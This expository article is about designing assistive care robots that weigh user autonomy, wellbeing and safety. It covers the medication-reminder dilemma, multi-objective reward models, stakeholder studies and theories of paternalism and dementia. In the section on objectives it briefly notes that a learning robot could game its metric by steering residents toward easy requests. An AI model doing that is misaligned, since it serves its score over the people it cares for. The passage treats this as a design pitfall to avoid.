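# Designing assistive robots that balance user preferences against ethical constraints

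## What an assistive robot has to decide

An assistive robot helps a person, its user, with daily living. It may do physical work or help through social contact, by reminding, encouraging and keeping the user company. Many of the people who use such robots, or may soon, are old, ill or disabled, and some live in care homes or alone with occasional visits from a care worker. What the user wants can conflict with the user's own health, with safety, or with the claims of other people. Designers therefore want the robot to do what the user prefers while keeping within ethical constraints, which are limits on its conduct that a user's preference alone cannot lift. Research on this problem draws on long-standing work in medical ethics about when one person may overrule another's choice, and on machine learning methods for pursuing several goals together.

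Roboticists call a machine autonomous when it acts without human commands, while ethicists use "autonomy" to mean a person's ability to make and act on their own decisions. Because these meanings are easy to confuse, "user autonomy" here means the person's ability, and "robot independence" means how much the robot does without a command.

### Physical and social assistance

*On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021), a policy study from Leiden University, divides assistive robots into physical and social ones. A feeding robot, for example, is a physical robot that brings food to a person who cannot manage a spoon, which gives them some privacy at mealtimes. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch worry that a general belief that robots dehumanise care could stop anyone from building such machines.

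A socially assistive robot leaves the task to the user. Maja Matarić and David Feil-Seifer defined the term in 2005. In the standard examples, the robot coaches a stroke patient through rehabilitation exercises or helps a child with autism practise taking turns. *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, published in Bioethics Today, describes a current example, a robot that offers conversation and emotional support to people with mild cognitive impairment. This condition is a greater decline in mental ability than normal ageing brings, and it affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over. The researchers think such a robot would also have to help with chores, safety checks and medication reminders to be of real use at home.

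Some robots give both physical and social help. Engineers can programme the Care-O-bot, a mobile household robot, to fetch and lift things, and also to remind an older person of appointments or call for help after a fall. The distinction still matters for ethics because a social robot succeeds only by influencing what the user chooses to do, which can easily conflict with what the user wants.

### The medication dilemma

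Machine ethics research often uses the case of a robot that reminds someone to take medicine. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated a version of it in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*. A robot in a care setting reminds a resident to take her medicine. She snoozes the reminder once, as she would an alarm clock, and then acknowledges it. The robot, which can detect with good accuracy whether she has taken the dose, finds that she has not. It can now report the missed dose to a care worker elsewhere, remind her again, or only record what happened and reset its timer.

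| Option | Wellbeing | User autonomy | Autonomy score in Ramanayake and Nallur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report at once | Best protected: a care worker can act quickly | Worst: counts the same as disobeying her | −0.7 |
| Remind again | Some gain, if she responds | Leaves her free to choose, but presses her | −0.1 × number of follow-ups |
| Only record | Not the best outcome for her health | Best of the three: lets her decision stand | +0.5 |

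A care worker goes through the log several times a week, so recording does not hide anything. It differs from reporting mostly in timing, and how much the delay matters depends on the medicine. Ramanayake and Nallur distinguish three levels of impact, with a painkiller as the example of the lowest, blood pressure medication in the middle and insulin at the top, where a missed dose can be fatal. A two-day wait before someone reads the log would do little harm with the painkiller but could be fatal with insulin.

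Reminding again is probably a sensible compromise the first time. But Ramanayake and Nallur observe that a robot that keeps reminding gets the same result as one that records, with the dose still untaken. Each follow-up also lowers the autonomy score, which reaches −0.7 by the seventh, the same as for a report.

The score for recording depends on the assumption, which Ramanayake and Nallur state openly, that the resident meant to skip the dose. If she acknowledged the reminder, went to fetch a glass of water and forgot why, the robot isn't respecting a decision by leaving the dose untaken. A user with mild cognitive impairment might do this often. The robot has the same evidence in both situations, an acknowledgement and an untaken dose, and its detector will sometimes be wrong about the dose.

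Ramanayake and Nallur took the dilemma from Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, who had taken the underlying conflict from medical ethics. The early version did not involve a robot. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) asked whether a healthcare professional should try again to change the mind of a competent adult who rejects a recommended treatment, or accept the decision as final. For the right answers in particular cases, they relied on their project's ethicist and on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whose *Deciding for Others* (1989) had set out a general theory of care decisions for patients who are not competent to make their own, with a detailed analysis of competence.

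The Andersons then studied the same conflict in a machine instead of a clinic. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) derives ethical principles from example cases in four domains, one of which is medication reminding. In Scientific American, they also describe a robot that uses such a principle to decide how often to remind a patient. In one of their scenarios, a doctor has prescribed a medicine that brings a small benefit if the patient takes it at a set time. The patient hears the reminder but does not want the medicine, and the system has to decide whether to notify an overseer.

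In the 2006 clinical case, the patient refuses out loud and a doctor can ask why, but the resident in the 2024 case has in effect agreed and then done nothing, which is harder to interpret. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) scored a reminder 0 for respect for autonomy, a warning −1 and a notification −2. In both these scores and Ramanayake and Nallur's, telling a third party reduces the user's autonomy more than a reminder does, but only in Ramanayake and Nallur's does a reminder reduce it at all.

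### Why a preference has moral weight

Medical ethicists would treat the patient's wishes in the medication dilemma as part of ethics, not as something opposed to it. The 2006 article uses a standard list of duties in medicine, from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: do good, avoid harm, be just, and respect the patient's autonomy. The duty to respect autonomy reflects a move away from paternalism, the practice of overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. A clinicians' checklist in the University of Washington's *Bioethics Tools* lists patient preferences under respect for autonomy.

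One case in the 2006 article shows how strong the duty can be. A patient has an infection that will probably kill him without an antibiotic, which would almost certainly cure it. He refuses the drug for long-standing religious reasons. Anderson and colleagues hold that the health worker must accept his decision, because he is competent, the choice is fully his own, and it concerns his own body. They take his death seriously, but think it gives nobody the right to keep pressing him.

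Other refusals are less clear. A case commentary in I.M. Matters (2008) concerns a 78-year-old woman with failing kidneys and early Alzheimer's disease who refuses dialysis. She wants to live but does not believe she needs the treatment, and her children beg the doctors to force her. The commentator describes a conflict between her right to self-determination and the doctors' responsibility for her wellbeing. Her refusal also conflicts with her wish to stay alive, so it is not obvious which of the two a doctor would respect by doing as she asks.

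The choice between recording and reporting is therefore partly a choice between two ethical values, though many wishes carry little moral weight of this kind. The Andersons imagine two residents who both want the television remote. The robot gives it to the one who did not get her programme the day before, because that is fair and does not seriously harm the other's autonomy.

User autonomy has to be one of the system's ethical objectives, alongside wellbeing. Suppose a team builds one component to satisfy the user and a separate ethical component to check the results. If the ethical component measures only health, it would favour reporting every missed dose, including painkillers, because it would not account for the ethical reasons to leave the resident alone.

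### The dilemma as a learning problem

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot does not learn this way, but the terms of reinforcement learning describe their case well.

The *state* is everything about the situation that bears on the robot's next step, including whether the resident snoozed or acknowledged the reminder, whether the dose is still untaken, how many times the robot has followed up, and how much the medicine matters. An *action* is what the robot does in a state, such as remind, report or record. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. "Remind twice, then report" and "always record" are both policies. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number the designer has assigned to the result. An *episode* is one run of the task, here a medication cycle from the first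 reminder until the robot resets its timer. (Ramanayake and Nallur stop their simulation after at most 29 steps.) The *return* is the total reward over one episode, and learning means adjusting the policy to raise the average return.

A Markov decision process joins these parts in one mathematical model. It adds the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action, and assumes that nothing else about the past affects that probability. One skipped blood pressure tablet may do little harm, so if every cycle is a fresh episode with no memory of the last, a robot could record skipped tablets for a month and get a decent return each time. The designer therefore has to include this history in the state, as Ramanayake and Nallur do with a count of missed doses.

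If the robot's reward is a single number, the designer must decide in advance how many points to deduct for a missed dose compared with an unwanted report. Mannion, Heintz and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI*, raise the same difficulty about a self-driving car that hits a piece of street furniture. They regard any penalty, whether 10, 100 or a million, as arbitrary. They add that once a designer combines several concerns into one number, the machine can hardly work out which part of its conduct earned which part of the reward.

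### Rewards as vectors, and the Pareto front

A *multi-objective Markov decision process* keeps the concerns apart. Formally it consists of six things, (S, A, T, γ, μ, **R**):

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- γ, a number from 0 to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.
- μ gives the probability of each starting state.
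- **R** is the reward function. It yields a vector, a list with one number for each objective.

Everything except **R** is the same as in the ordinary model. With wellbeing and user autonomy as the objectives, each reward has two numbers, and so does the return. The value of a policy π is its expected return,

**V**(π) = E[ **r**₀ + γ**r**₁ + γ²**r**₂ + … ],

where **r**ₜ is the reward vector at step t and E stands for the average over all the ways an episode can go. With γ = 1 the sum is the plain total.

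Any two numbers have an order, but two lists may not. A policy π *dominates* another policy π′ if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for every objective i, and Vⱼ(π) > Vⱼ(π′) for at least one objective j.

The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. A designer who starts from a policy on the front can improve one objective only by worsening another.

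Ramanayake and Nallur's scores provide a small example if we treat each option as a complete policy. For a resident who has not previously missed a dose of blood pressure medication, their wellbeing formula gives recording a score of about −0.8. They reverse the sign for reporting, giving about +0.8, which amounts to assuming that the care worker repairs the harm in full. Written as (wellbeing, autonomy), recording is (−0.8, +0.5) and reporting is (+0.8, −0.7), so neither dominates the other. Physically restraining the resident scores −1 on the autonomy scale, and the wellbeing formula would give it the same +0.8 as reporting. Reporting therefore dominates restraint, at (+0.8, −1), and anyone who accepts these scores and cares at all about the resident's autonomy has no reason to choose restraint.

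Changing one score can overturn that conclusion, though. A designer might raise the wellbeing score for restraint to +0.9, arguing that a robot that holds the resident down can make sure she swallows the tablet, whereas a care worker may come late. No other option then dominates restraint, so it joins the Pareto front. A dominance test removes an option only if some alternative matches or beats it on every objective. An option that is appalling on one objective but slightly ahead on another passes, and the designer needs an ethical constraint to rule it out.

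The front also doesn't determine what the robot should do with this resident today, because recording and reporting are both on it. To choose between them, the designer needs a *utility function*, a formula that turns the list of returns into one number. The simplest is a weighted sum, which Mannion and colleagues consider hard to tune.

The natural first step in designing an assistive robot is to decide whose preferences count. Designers then define wellbeing, user autonomy and safety as objectives and choose how to combine them. Next they train the robot within limits it must not cross and have it learn its user's preferences. They add explicit rules, then test the robot and decide who can override it.

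## Whose preferences should count

An assistive robot serves one user, but what it does for that user also affects other people. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2017) examines the resulting conflicts in ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the Care-O-bot as a companion for frail older people who live alone. Draper and Sorell wrote four scenarios in which an older person and someone else disagree about how to use the robot. The table draws on those scenarios and on the project's other work.

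| Party | Main interest | Example of a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| User | Running her own life at home | Marie, 78, has leg ulcers that heal better if she moves around. She wants the robot to fetch her drinks, but her nurse wants her to walk to the kitchen and let the robot carry them back. |
| Relatives | Less worry and less extra work | Louis, 75, falls about once a week. His daughters-in-law want the robot to alert them every time, and he refuses. |
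| Care staff | Decent working conditions | Recordings can expose poor care, which protects the user, but some staff object to a machine that watches them work. |
| Visitors | Their own privacy | The Care-O-bot gives the user's orders more authority than a visitor's, so a guest who asks it to stop filming could get nowhere. |
| The institution that pays | Results for its money | A health authority lends out a robot to keep a user active. She ignores its prompts, and the authority wants to give it to someone else. |
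| Manufacturer | A profitable product | A company can earn money from data about older people while they see none of the benefit. |

The same party can have a strong claim on one question and a weak one on another. Louis's daughters-in-law have a stake in fall alerts because they took turns staying with him for days after he once fell, lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. They also want to block the poker site where he often loses money, but that claim is weaker. The people who discussed the case with Draper and Sorell did not think relatives could interfere with an older person's way of life to protect an inheritance.

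If a resident skips her insulin, a care worker who would have to handle the emergency has good reason to want an early report, much more than a son who simply likes to know what his mother is doing.

### The argument for user autonomy

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, propose six values for the design of home robots:

- autonomy, being able to set one's own goals and choose the means
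- independence, being able to pursue those goals without other people's permission, help or money
- enablement, having the means to reach them
- safety, being able to avoid pain or harm
- privacy, being able to act unobserved
- social connectedness, having regular contact with friends and loved ones.

When these conflict, they argue, autonomy should normally win.

Their argument starts from the way we treat younger adults. A middle-aged man may depend on his daughter for meals and laundry, but her disapproval doesn't determine whom he may see. Giving an older woman less freedom than him would be justified only if being old made her less able to run her life. Reduced mobility and a worse memory aren't enough, because many younger people with the same problems make their own decisions, including bad ones. An older person who has capacity, the mental ability to make the decision in question,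 therefore keeps the same right as other adults to make mistakes and take the consequences.

Sorell and Draper do not think safety should rank highest, because many threats to safety lead to minor or tolerable harm. An older user may prefer a week of bruises to a week in a chair, and younger adults are free to make that choice. She should therefore be able to switch off the robot's prompts to use a walking frame. More serious harm can be different. The robot ethicists Sharkey and Sharkey asked what a lifting robot should do if its user told it to drop her from a high balcony. Sorell and Draper agree that it should refuse, mainly because a robot could not normally tell whether such a request was competent and autonomous.

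The user's preferences can override the goal of social connectedness more easily. Contact with other people is usually good for health, but it can also give meddlesome people more influence over the user, so the user should decide whom to see, if anyone.

Sorell and Draper therefore rank autonomy above safety only until the likely harm is major. They want this threshold to be high, because a cautious safety regime could otherwise take away most of a user's freedom. They do not say exactly where it lies, and they note that a fall that is minor at 45 may not be minor at 90. In the medication dilemma, the harm from missing a painkiller is well below any reasonable threshold, and the harm from missing insulin is above it. Blood pressure tablets are harder to place, because the harm depends on how many the user misses. For competent users in general, Sorell and Draper prefer a sensor that alerts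 the user to an untaken tablet, rather than alerting a remote carer, and leaves the user free to take it or not.

The framework gives less guidance about users who endanger others, because all six values belong to the user. Suppose a care home resident asks the robot to bring her cigarettes in bed. Her neighbours could die in a fire, but none of the six values covers them. The argument behind the framework still applies, because it extends the norms of ordinary adult life to older people, and ordinary adults have no right to put their neighbours at serious risk. *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework* (Draper and Sorell, 2014), a report to the project, describes autonomous adults as free to make irrational and even immoral choices, but only within the limits set by law.

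It is harder to say what a user owes the people who look after her. In another scenario, Nina, who is 70 and has had a stroke, shouts at her daughter and has been so rude that two cleaners have refused to work for her. Sorell and Draper consider the objection that their framework is too individualistic, since it treats carers as a threat to autonomy and overlooks their hard work and sacrifice. On this view, a user's autonomy should count for less the more her care restricts other people's choices. Sorell and Draper are not persuaded, and put the burden of proof on carers. However, they assume a user with moderate physical disability and an almost intact mind, so they leave the objection unanswered for someone who needs help day and night.

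### Focus groups in three countries

Draper, Sorell and their partners held 21 focus groups with 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the UK to find out whether potential users would rank the values in the same way. Each group consisted of older people, informal carers such as relatives, or paid carers. The groups discussed the four scenarios without seeing the framework.

All three kinds of group valued autonomy highly, but they differed over how far to take it. Older participants tended to think that the older person's wishes should prevail if compromise failed. Informal carers relied on persuasion and accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers were the least willing to make concessions. One would have told Louis that staff could not keep supporting him at home unless he accepted fall alerts. Others pointed out that they had to share their time fairly among clients.

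Reminders to take prescribed medicine caused little controversy. Participants were more divided about a robot that discourages smoking, drinking or a poor diet, because they doubted that a robot should limit the risks older people take with their own health. In Nina's scenario, the robot withholds help until she says please and thank you, and participants generally disapproved of this as an attempt to change her character.

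Falls were the main exception. The predominant view in every group was that the robot should call for help after a fall even if the user had told it not to. Participants wanted to give Louis time to get up first but did not agree on how long. One suggested an alarm if he stayed in the same spot for ten minutes, but participants spoke vaguely of the point at which he would come to harm without help. Louis could choose whom the robot alerted and adjust the delay within narrow limits, but he could not turn the alert off.

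Draper and Sorell concluded that protection from particularly serious harm was almost as important as autonomy, and that safety might matter more than they had thought. They applied the same reasoning to medication, arguing that a robot should raise an alarm if missed doses become dangerous, though the user may want a higher threshold than carers are comfortable with.

These findings support having a threshold, but don't help much in deciding where to set it. Draper and Sorell chose scenarios that would bring out conflicts between their six values, which they say almost certainly biased the results. They also coded the English transcripts themselves. They did not count opinions, so readers can't tell how many participants would have overruled Louis.

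### Residents, staff and relatives in a nursing home

ACCOMPANY's users lived alone, whereas in a nursing home staff and other residents are always nearby. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied a planned robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments and walk with them to the therapy room. They recruited 23 people at one Swiss home: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, they asked what mattered in each of the robot's six tasks. They then asked people to pick the three most important values for each task from 14 cards, each of which named and defined one value. They also ran two focus groups, one with residents, who watched a real robot demonstrate possible interactions.

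Every group accepted that a resident may refuse therapy, but all except the residents wanted the robot to offer encouragement before accepting a refusal. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice, then judge from the person's reaction whether a few more words would help. The therapist wondered whether a robot could pick up such nuances.

The groups agreed less about how residents should get back to their rooms. Some residents wanted to return alone, one of them to avoid burdening the robot. Caregivers worried about residents who cannot assess the danger, and one said that safety comes first in such cases. If a resident goes missing, staff also have to leave other residents to look for her.

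Zhong and Schmiedel nevertheless side with the resident. They recommend that the robot negotiate, accept her decision if she insists, and notify staff, who can then intervene. This is a reasonable compromise, but it reduces her autonomy somewhat, much as reporting a missed dose would, because she can't walk back alone without staff knowing.

Participants mentioned safety much more often than autonomy, but this is weak evidence about which matters more. As Zhong and Schmiedel point out, safety is relevant throughout the walk, while autonomy came up mostly when a resident refused therapy.

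All the relatives interviewed disliked the idea of giving the robot information about the family to make conversation. A resident might be happy to chat with it about her grandchildren, but she would be sharing details about people who had not agreed. A study of residents alone could easily have missed this conflict.

Staff also differ in their priorities. Zhong and Schmiedel describe an earlier study in which Kim and colleagues presented two dilemmas to caregivers and medical staff. The two groups reached similar decisions about an older adult who does not take medicine despite a robot's reminders, but they disagreed about a camera that detects falls in the bathroom. Medical staff were concerned about dignity and wanted to respect a request to stop filming, while caregivers considered observation necessary to their work.

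### Caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile

In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) looked at whether caregivers' views vary between countries. They surveyed 298 people who reported working in or belonging to the healthcare sector, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Each participant watched short videos of four types of robot, which delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, monitored vital signs or assisted with walking. Participants rated each type on seven-point scales and could answer open questions about ethics.

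Both groups liked the robots, giving them average overall ratings of about 5.5 to 6.6. They rated robots that assist with walking about a third of a point higher on ethical grounds than robots that lift patients into bed or monitor them. Participants in Mexico and Chile had more positive attitudes than those in the United States but were less likely to intend to use the robots. Their intention scores averaged 3.5 to 3.8, compared with 4.3 to 4.9 in the United States.

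The written answers are more useful for deciding whose preferences count. Both groups raised fairness, but US participants tended to mean biased algorithms, while those in Mexico and Chile mostly meant who could afford a robot. US participants also mentioned safety and accountability more often, while the others more often mentioned relationships and the particular setting. Both groups doubted that robots were suitable for psychiatric wards or children's care, where patients may not understand what the machine is.

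A designer who consults staff in only one country may therefore build that country's priorities into a robot sold elsewhere. But the differences between countries were fairly small, and Londoño and colleagues cannot separate the effects of nationality and language, because the US participants answered in English and the rest in Spanish. They also did not survey patients, and none of their four robots tries to persuade anyone to take medicine or go to therapy.

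University College Dublin's *Most willing to accept caregiving robots as solution to long-term care challenge* describes a larger survey that did include older people, along with caregivers, families and robot developers. Researchers there and at Chiba University in Japan questioned nearly 5,000 people, most of whom were cautiously open to robots in home care. But their openness to robots doesn't settle whose instructions a robot should follow.

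### Earlier and present wishes in dementia

Sorell and Draper's framework covers only people with mental capacity, so it doesn't apply directly to many users with advanced dementia. In the ACCOMPANY focus groups, Draper and Sorell found that participants gave a user's wishes less weight as her capacity declined, particularly if carers thought the wishes irrational or harmful. A designer then has to decide what should guide the robot instead, and one possibility is what the user wanted before she became ill.

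The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defends this answer in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who struck a medical student as remarkably happy. Dworkin asks us to imagine that she had signed a document while still competent, refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. If she now catches pneumonia, should doctors treat her?

Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest. *Experiential interests* are in things we enjoy as we do them, such as good food or music. *Critical interests* are in what we think makes our life as a whole a good one, such as raising children well. He holds that the point of autonomy is to let people shape their lives by their own character and convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so her present wishes are not an exercise of autonomy and cannot cancel her earlier decision. Dworkin calls the continuing authority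 of that decision *precedent autonomy*. He grants that we might have other reasons to treat a contented woman, but maintains that doing so would violate her autonomy.

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, disagrees with Dworkin in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argues that many people take life as it comes and have no settled view of how their life as a whole should go, so critical interests may matter less to them than Dworkin assumes. People who sign advance directives often know little about what life with dementia will be like, and once they are ill they can't use what they learn to reconsider. Dresser also takes seriously the idea that severe dementia may weaken the connection between the earlier and later person so much that the earlier one has little right to bind the later one. She would give priority to the patient's present experience and welfare.

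In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that autonomy depends on more than having desires, but thinks Dworkin asks for too much. For her, it depends on the capacity to value. A person who values something would think it a mistake to stop caring about it, whereas she might not mind losing a mere desire. Valuing doesn't require a view of one's whole life, and many people in the early and middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can still do it. If they can't work out how to act on their values, carers should help them do so.

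The main question is therefore what a person must still be able to do for her present wishes to have authority. Jaworska's answer helps with the case of the woman with early Alzheimer's disease who refused dialysis. If she still values staying alive, her doctors can argue that treatment serves one of her present values, without relying on anything she said years ago.

Assistive robots usually face smaller decisions. Suppose a resident agreed, before her dementia, that the robot should report missed blood pressure tablets, and now she tells it to leave her alone. On Dworkin's view, the old agreement has special authority if it expressed a conviction about how she wanted to live, but a routine consent form may not express one. Dresser would ask how the reports and the missed tablets affect her now. For Jaworska, much depends on whether the refusal comes from something she still values, such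 as managing by herself, or from passing irritation. The robot can't tell which it is, so someone who knows her has to judge.

Even when a user clearly lacks capacity, carers are not free to impose whatever they choose. Draper and Sorell note that coercing people who cannot make autonomous choices can still cause them distress and pain, and can make them afraid of the services meant to help them.

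### Four ways to settle a conflict

The simplest way to settle a conflict is to give the user a veto. Draper and Sorell would normally let an older person veto the robot's sharing of data with particular relatives or professionals. A veto is easy to understand and doesn't depend on how well the user argues. But their participants would not accept a veto over fall alerts. And if the user can switch off the monitoring, a carer who wants to hide bad treatment can force her to do it.

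An agreement before installation lets the parties set limits while nothing is urgent. Under Draper and Sorell's proposal, the provider explains what the robot can do, asks which functions would be useful, and tells the user how she can refuse or withdraw cooperation. She can find out what living with the robot is like during a trial period, and what she would lose without it during a trial removal. Repeatedly ignoring the agreement leads to an interview, where she can see the evidence and respond. The provider would consider taking the robot away only after that interview.

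Many participants thought it fair to hold users to such an agreement, but one added that she was assuming nobody had forced the user to choose between the robot and a care home. If the user did face that choice, her signature is much weaker evidence of what she wants. Sorell and Draper also note that taking away a robot because the user ignores its exercise prompts takes away everything else it does for her. An agreement also goes out of date, and if the user develops dementia, it becomes another earlier wish whose authority is disputed.

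Negotiation can accommodate changes like these. One paid carer suggested letting Marie decide when to do her walking, so that it did not interfere with her favourite television programme. Participants thought that people were good at negotiating and doubted that robots could be. A robot can repeat a request all day, but Draper and Sorell argue that persuading someone means giving her reasons she can accept or reject, and that wearing her down is closer to coercion.

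The parties do not always have equal power, either. If staff tell Louis to accept alerts or lose his home care, they are stating a condition more than negotiating. A resident who has missed her insulin may also not have time to negotiate.

Voting or averaging would give every party a say. Suppose a resident, her two children and a care worker each score a proposal that the robot report every missed painkiller, from −1 for strongly against to +1 for strongly in favour. The resident gives it −1 and the others give it +0.5 each. The average is

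(−1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = +0.125,

so the robot would report her. A simple vote gives the same result, by three to one. The average at least takes account of how strongly people feel, and it counts the interests of carers whom a veto would ignore.

The objection is that three people with a mild preference have overruled the one person who lives with the robot. The result also depends on how many relatives she has. If she had only one child, the average would be zero.

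A designer could give her opinion extra weight. If her share of the total weight is w and the others divide the rest equally, she wins this case when w is above 1/3. When w is above 1/2, she has a veto, because she can defeat even strong, unanimous opposition by scoring −1, though she may have to exaggerate her feelings to do so.

Averaging and voting make more sense when everyone involved lives with the result, as when residents decide how loudly a robot should speak in a shared lounge. For decisions about one resident's medicine, an agreement that gives her a veto is probably better. She and the staff could agree in advance that the robot will report missed insulin but only record missed painkillers, and she could refuse any wider sharing. A care worker would discuss a run of missed blood pressure tablets with her in person, and they would review the agreement regularly while she still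 had the capacity to change it.

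## Defining wellbeing, autonomy and safety as objectives

Even if the resident and the staff have agreed who decides about her medicine, the robot has nothing to maximise until a designer turns "she is doing well", "she decides for herself" and "she is safe" into numbers it can calculate from sensors and records. Mistakes in these definitions are hard to repair later, because a learning robot will raise whatever number it gets, whether or not her life improves.

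### What she asks for and what does her good

The simplest objective would count how often the robot does what its users ask. Users usually know far more about their own lives than an engineer does. The robot can also observe their requests and refusals directly, whereas it has to infer their wellbeing. Following their requests also avoids imposing someone else's idea of how to live well in old age.

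People sometimes ask for things that do them no good by their own standards. One woman with failing kidneys refused dialysis even though she wanted to live, because she wrongly believed she didn't need it. People also adjust their wishes to what they can get. A resident whom nobody has taken into the garden for months may stop asking, and a robot that measures the share of requests it satisfies would then record an improvement. A robot that learns can also influence what people ask for. If fetching a biscuit is easy and arranging a visit is hard, it can raise its score by prompting a resident to ask for biscuits.

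In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) raise a related objection to an earlier model of assistance, in which a human sets a goal and a robot helps to reach it. The model counts help with even a trivial goal as assistance, and it leaves out the user's rights and wellbeing.

A designer could aim at wellbeing directly, so that the robot responds to harms the user has not noticed. But someone has to choose the scale for measuring it. Health is the obvious candidate because carers already measure it, but a patient who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds can score very badly on health while living exactly as he thinks right. If the user has no part in choosing the scale, the objective is paternalistic whatever the robot does. London and Heidari also object to putting wellbeing on any single scale, because this assumes that a person can trade any part of her life against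 any other.

An intermediate target is what the user would want if she knew the facts and had thought about it. This avoids the dialysis mistake, but the robot can't observe what she would want under those conditions. London and Heidari use a version of this idea and add a minimum that does not depend on anyone's wishes.

### Capabilities in symbols

Their model builds on the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges a person's wellbeing by what she is able to do and be. This depends on her own abilities, the society around her, and her resources, which can include an assistive robot. To read a book of her choice, for example, an older woman needs adequate sight, the ability to read, a library she can reach, and no custom that keeps her out of it.

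| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b | One possible way of living, as a list of things she does and is |
| Q | All the ways of living open to her |
| θ | The minimum of each basic capability to which she is entitled |
| Q* | The members of Q that meet every minimum in θ |
| v(b) | How well b serves each of her considered goals, with one number per goal |
| u(b) | How well b satisfies some other preference, such as a passing desire |
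| M | The members of Q that no other member dominates on v |

M is a Pareto front of ways of living instead of policies. London and Heidari use Nussbaum's list of ten basic capabilities, which includes life, bodily health, practical reason, contact with others and play. The minimum can vary with a person's abilities, since a profound disability may make some levels impossible to achieve, but it does not vary with her wealth or country.

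The difference between v and u matters only for choices of some importance. A person doesn't need to consult her conception of the good life to pick a pencil. But when she makes a momentous choice by following a u that departs from v, London and Heidari consider this a breakdown in her agency.

They then set two conditions that any interaction must meet to be morally permissible. Writing Q′ and Q*′ for what is open to her afterwards:

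1. Q*′ is not empty, so she can still live in at least one way that meets every minimum.
2. For every b in M there is some b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b) on every goal, so she can still do as well by her own values as before.

Take a resident who cares about managing by herself and about her grandchildren's visits, and whose blood pressure tablets make her drowsy. Scored out of ten on those two goals, three ways of living might look like this:

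- A: she handles her own tablets and sometimes skips one before a visit, (8, 9)
- B: the robot reports every missed tablet and staff see that she takes it, (4, 5)
- C: she moves in with her daughter, (2, 10)

A dominates B, so M contains A and C. If the home sets the robot to report every missed tablet, A is no longer available. Neither B nor C matches A's score of 8 for managing by herself, so the change violates the second condition, although it may well satisfy the first. If the home had removed B instead, she would have had fewer options but would not have lost any that she had reason to want.

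A robot can behave permissibly without helping its user. In London and Heidari's definition, an interaction benefits someone if it matches or improves on every option in a set and improves on at least one. Improving Q as measured by u is a *weak* benefit, such as when a smart speaker saves someone from reaching for her phone. A *meaningful* benefit improves either Q*, measured by the basic capabilities, or M, measured by v. Suppose the robot user's doctor agrees to move her medication to bedtime and the robot reminds her then. She now has a new option at (8, 10), which is better than A and at least as good as C on both goals. This is a meaningful benefit, achieved without anyone overruling her.

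### Justified and unjustified paternalism

To explain when overruling someone can be right, London and Heidari adapt a case from Alan Goldman. Two friends are talking on a subway platform. One of them wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he boards the downtown train, and the other drags him off it. The interference is justified because it meets four requirements:

- The friend knows what he would choose if he were informed and thinking clearly.
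- He is unaware of a fact that would change his choice.
- There is no time to tell him.
- The burden of interfering does not outweigh the risk of leaving him alone.

If any of these requirements is not met, the paternalism is unjustified. A robot that immediately reports a missed blood pressure tablet almost always fails the third, because it could tell the resident that the tablet is still there. If she hears and understands this but still leaves the tablet, she probably isn't unaware of anything. The robot will rarely meet the first requirement, since it cannot distinguish a decision from a lapse of memory. Missed insulin is different if she is confused or does not respond, because the robot then cannot inform her, and a call to a care worker is a small burden compared with the danger.

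Unjustified paternalism violates the second condition whenever it takes away an option that matters to her plans, as reporting every tablet did in the example. London and Heidari add that it violates the first condition when it concerns a basic capability, such as control over one's body. This claim seems too strong, because the first condition as they have written it requires only that some acceptable way of living remain. The claim fits a resident under constant supervision better than one who has been reported once against her wishes. London and Heidari make an exception for choices too minor to affect her basic capabilities or her plans.

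Relatives can act paternalistically through a machine. London and Heidari imagine someone who buys a monitoring system for an older woman because he puts her safety above her privacy, although she values her privacy more. She might accept the system only because she depends on his help and fears losing it, which would make the arrangement coercive as well as paternalistic.

A resident can also ask for restrictions herself. In one of their examples, an older adult sets up a system in a calm moment to block scam calls because she knows she may be taken in. They defend such restrictions when the person starts them, aims them at specific behaviour and limits their length and extent. A resident could similarly tell the robot to report missed insulin doses.

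London and Heidari warn against treating any of this as an argument for paternalistic machines, because a helper's estimate of v will often be wrong. Their model covers competent adults at a single point in time and treats v as fixed. They offer it as a common vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and do not currently intend anyone to automate it.

### From beneficence to a reward

A reinforcement learner still needs a reward. In 2025, Nickelson, Perkins, London, Robinette and Tumer published work that brings beneficence, the duty to do good, into multi-objective reinforcement learning. Oregon State University's *AI that benefits humans and humanity* describes Anna Nickelson's doctoral research in Kagan Tumer's laboratory, where she simulated how AI systems trade off objectives. AI-CARING, a research institute funded by the US National Science Foundation, paid for the research.

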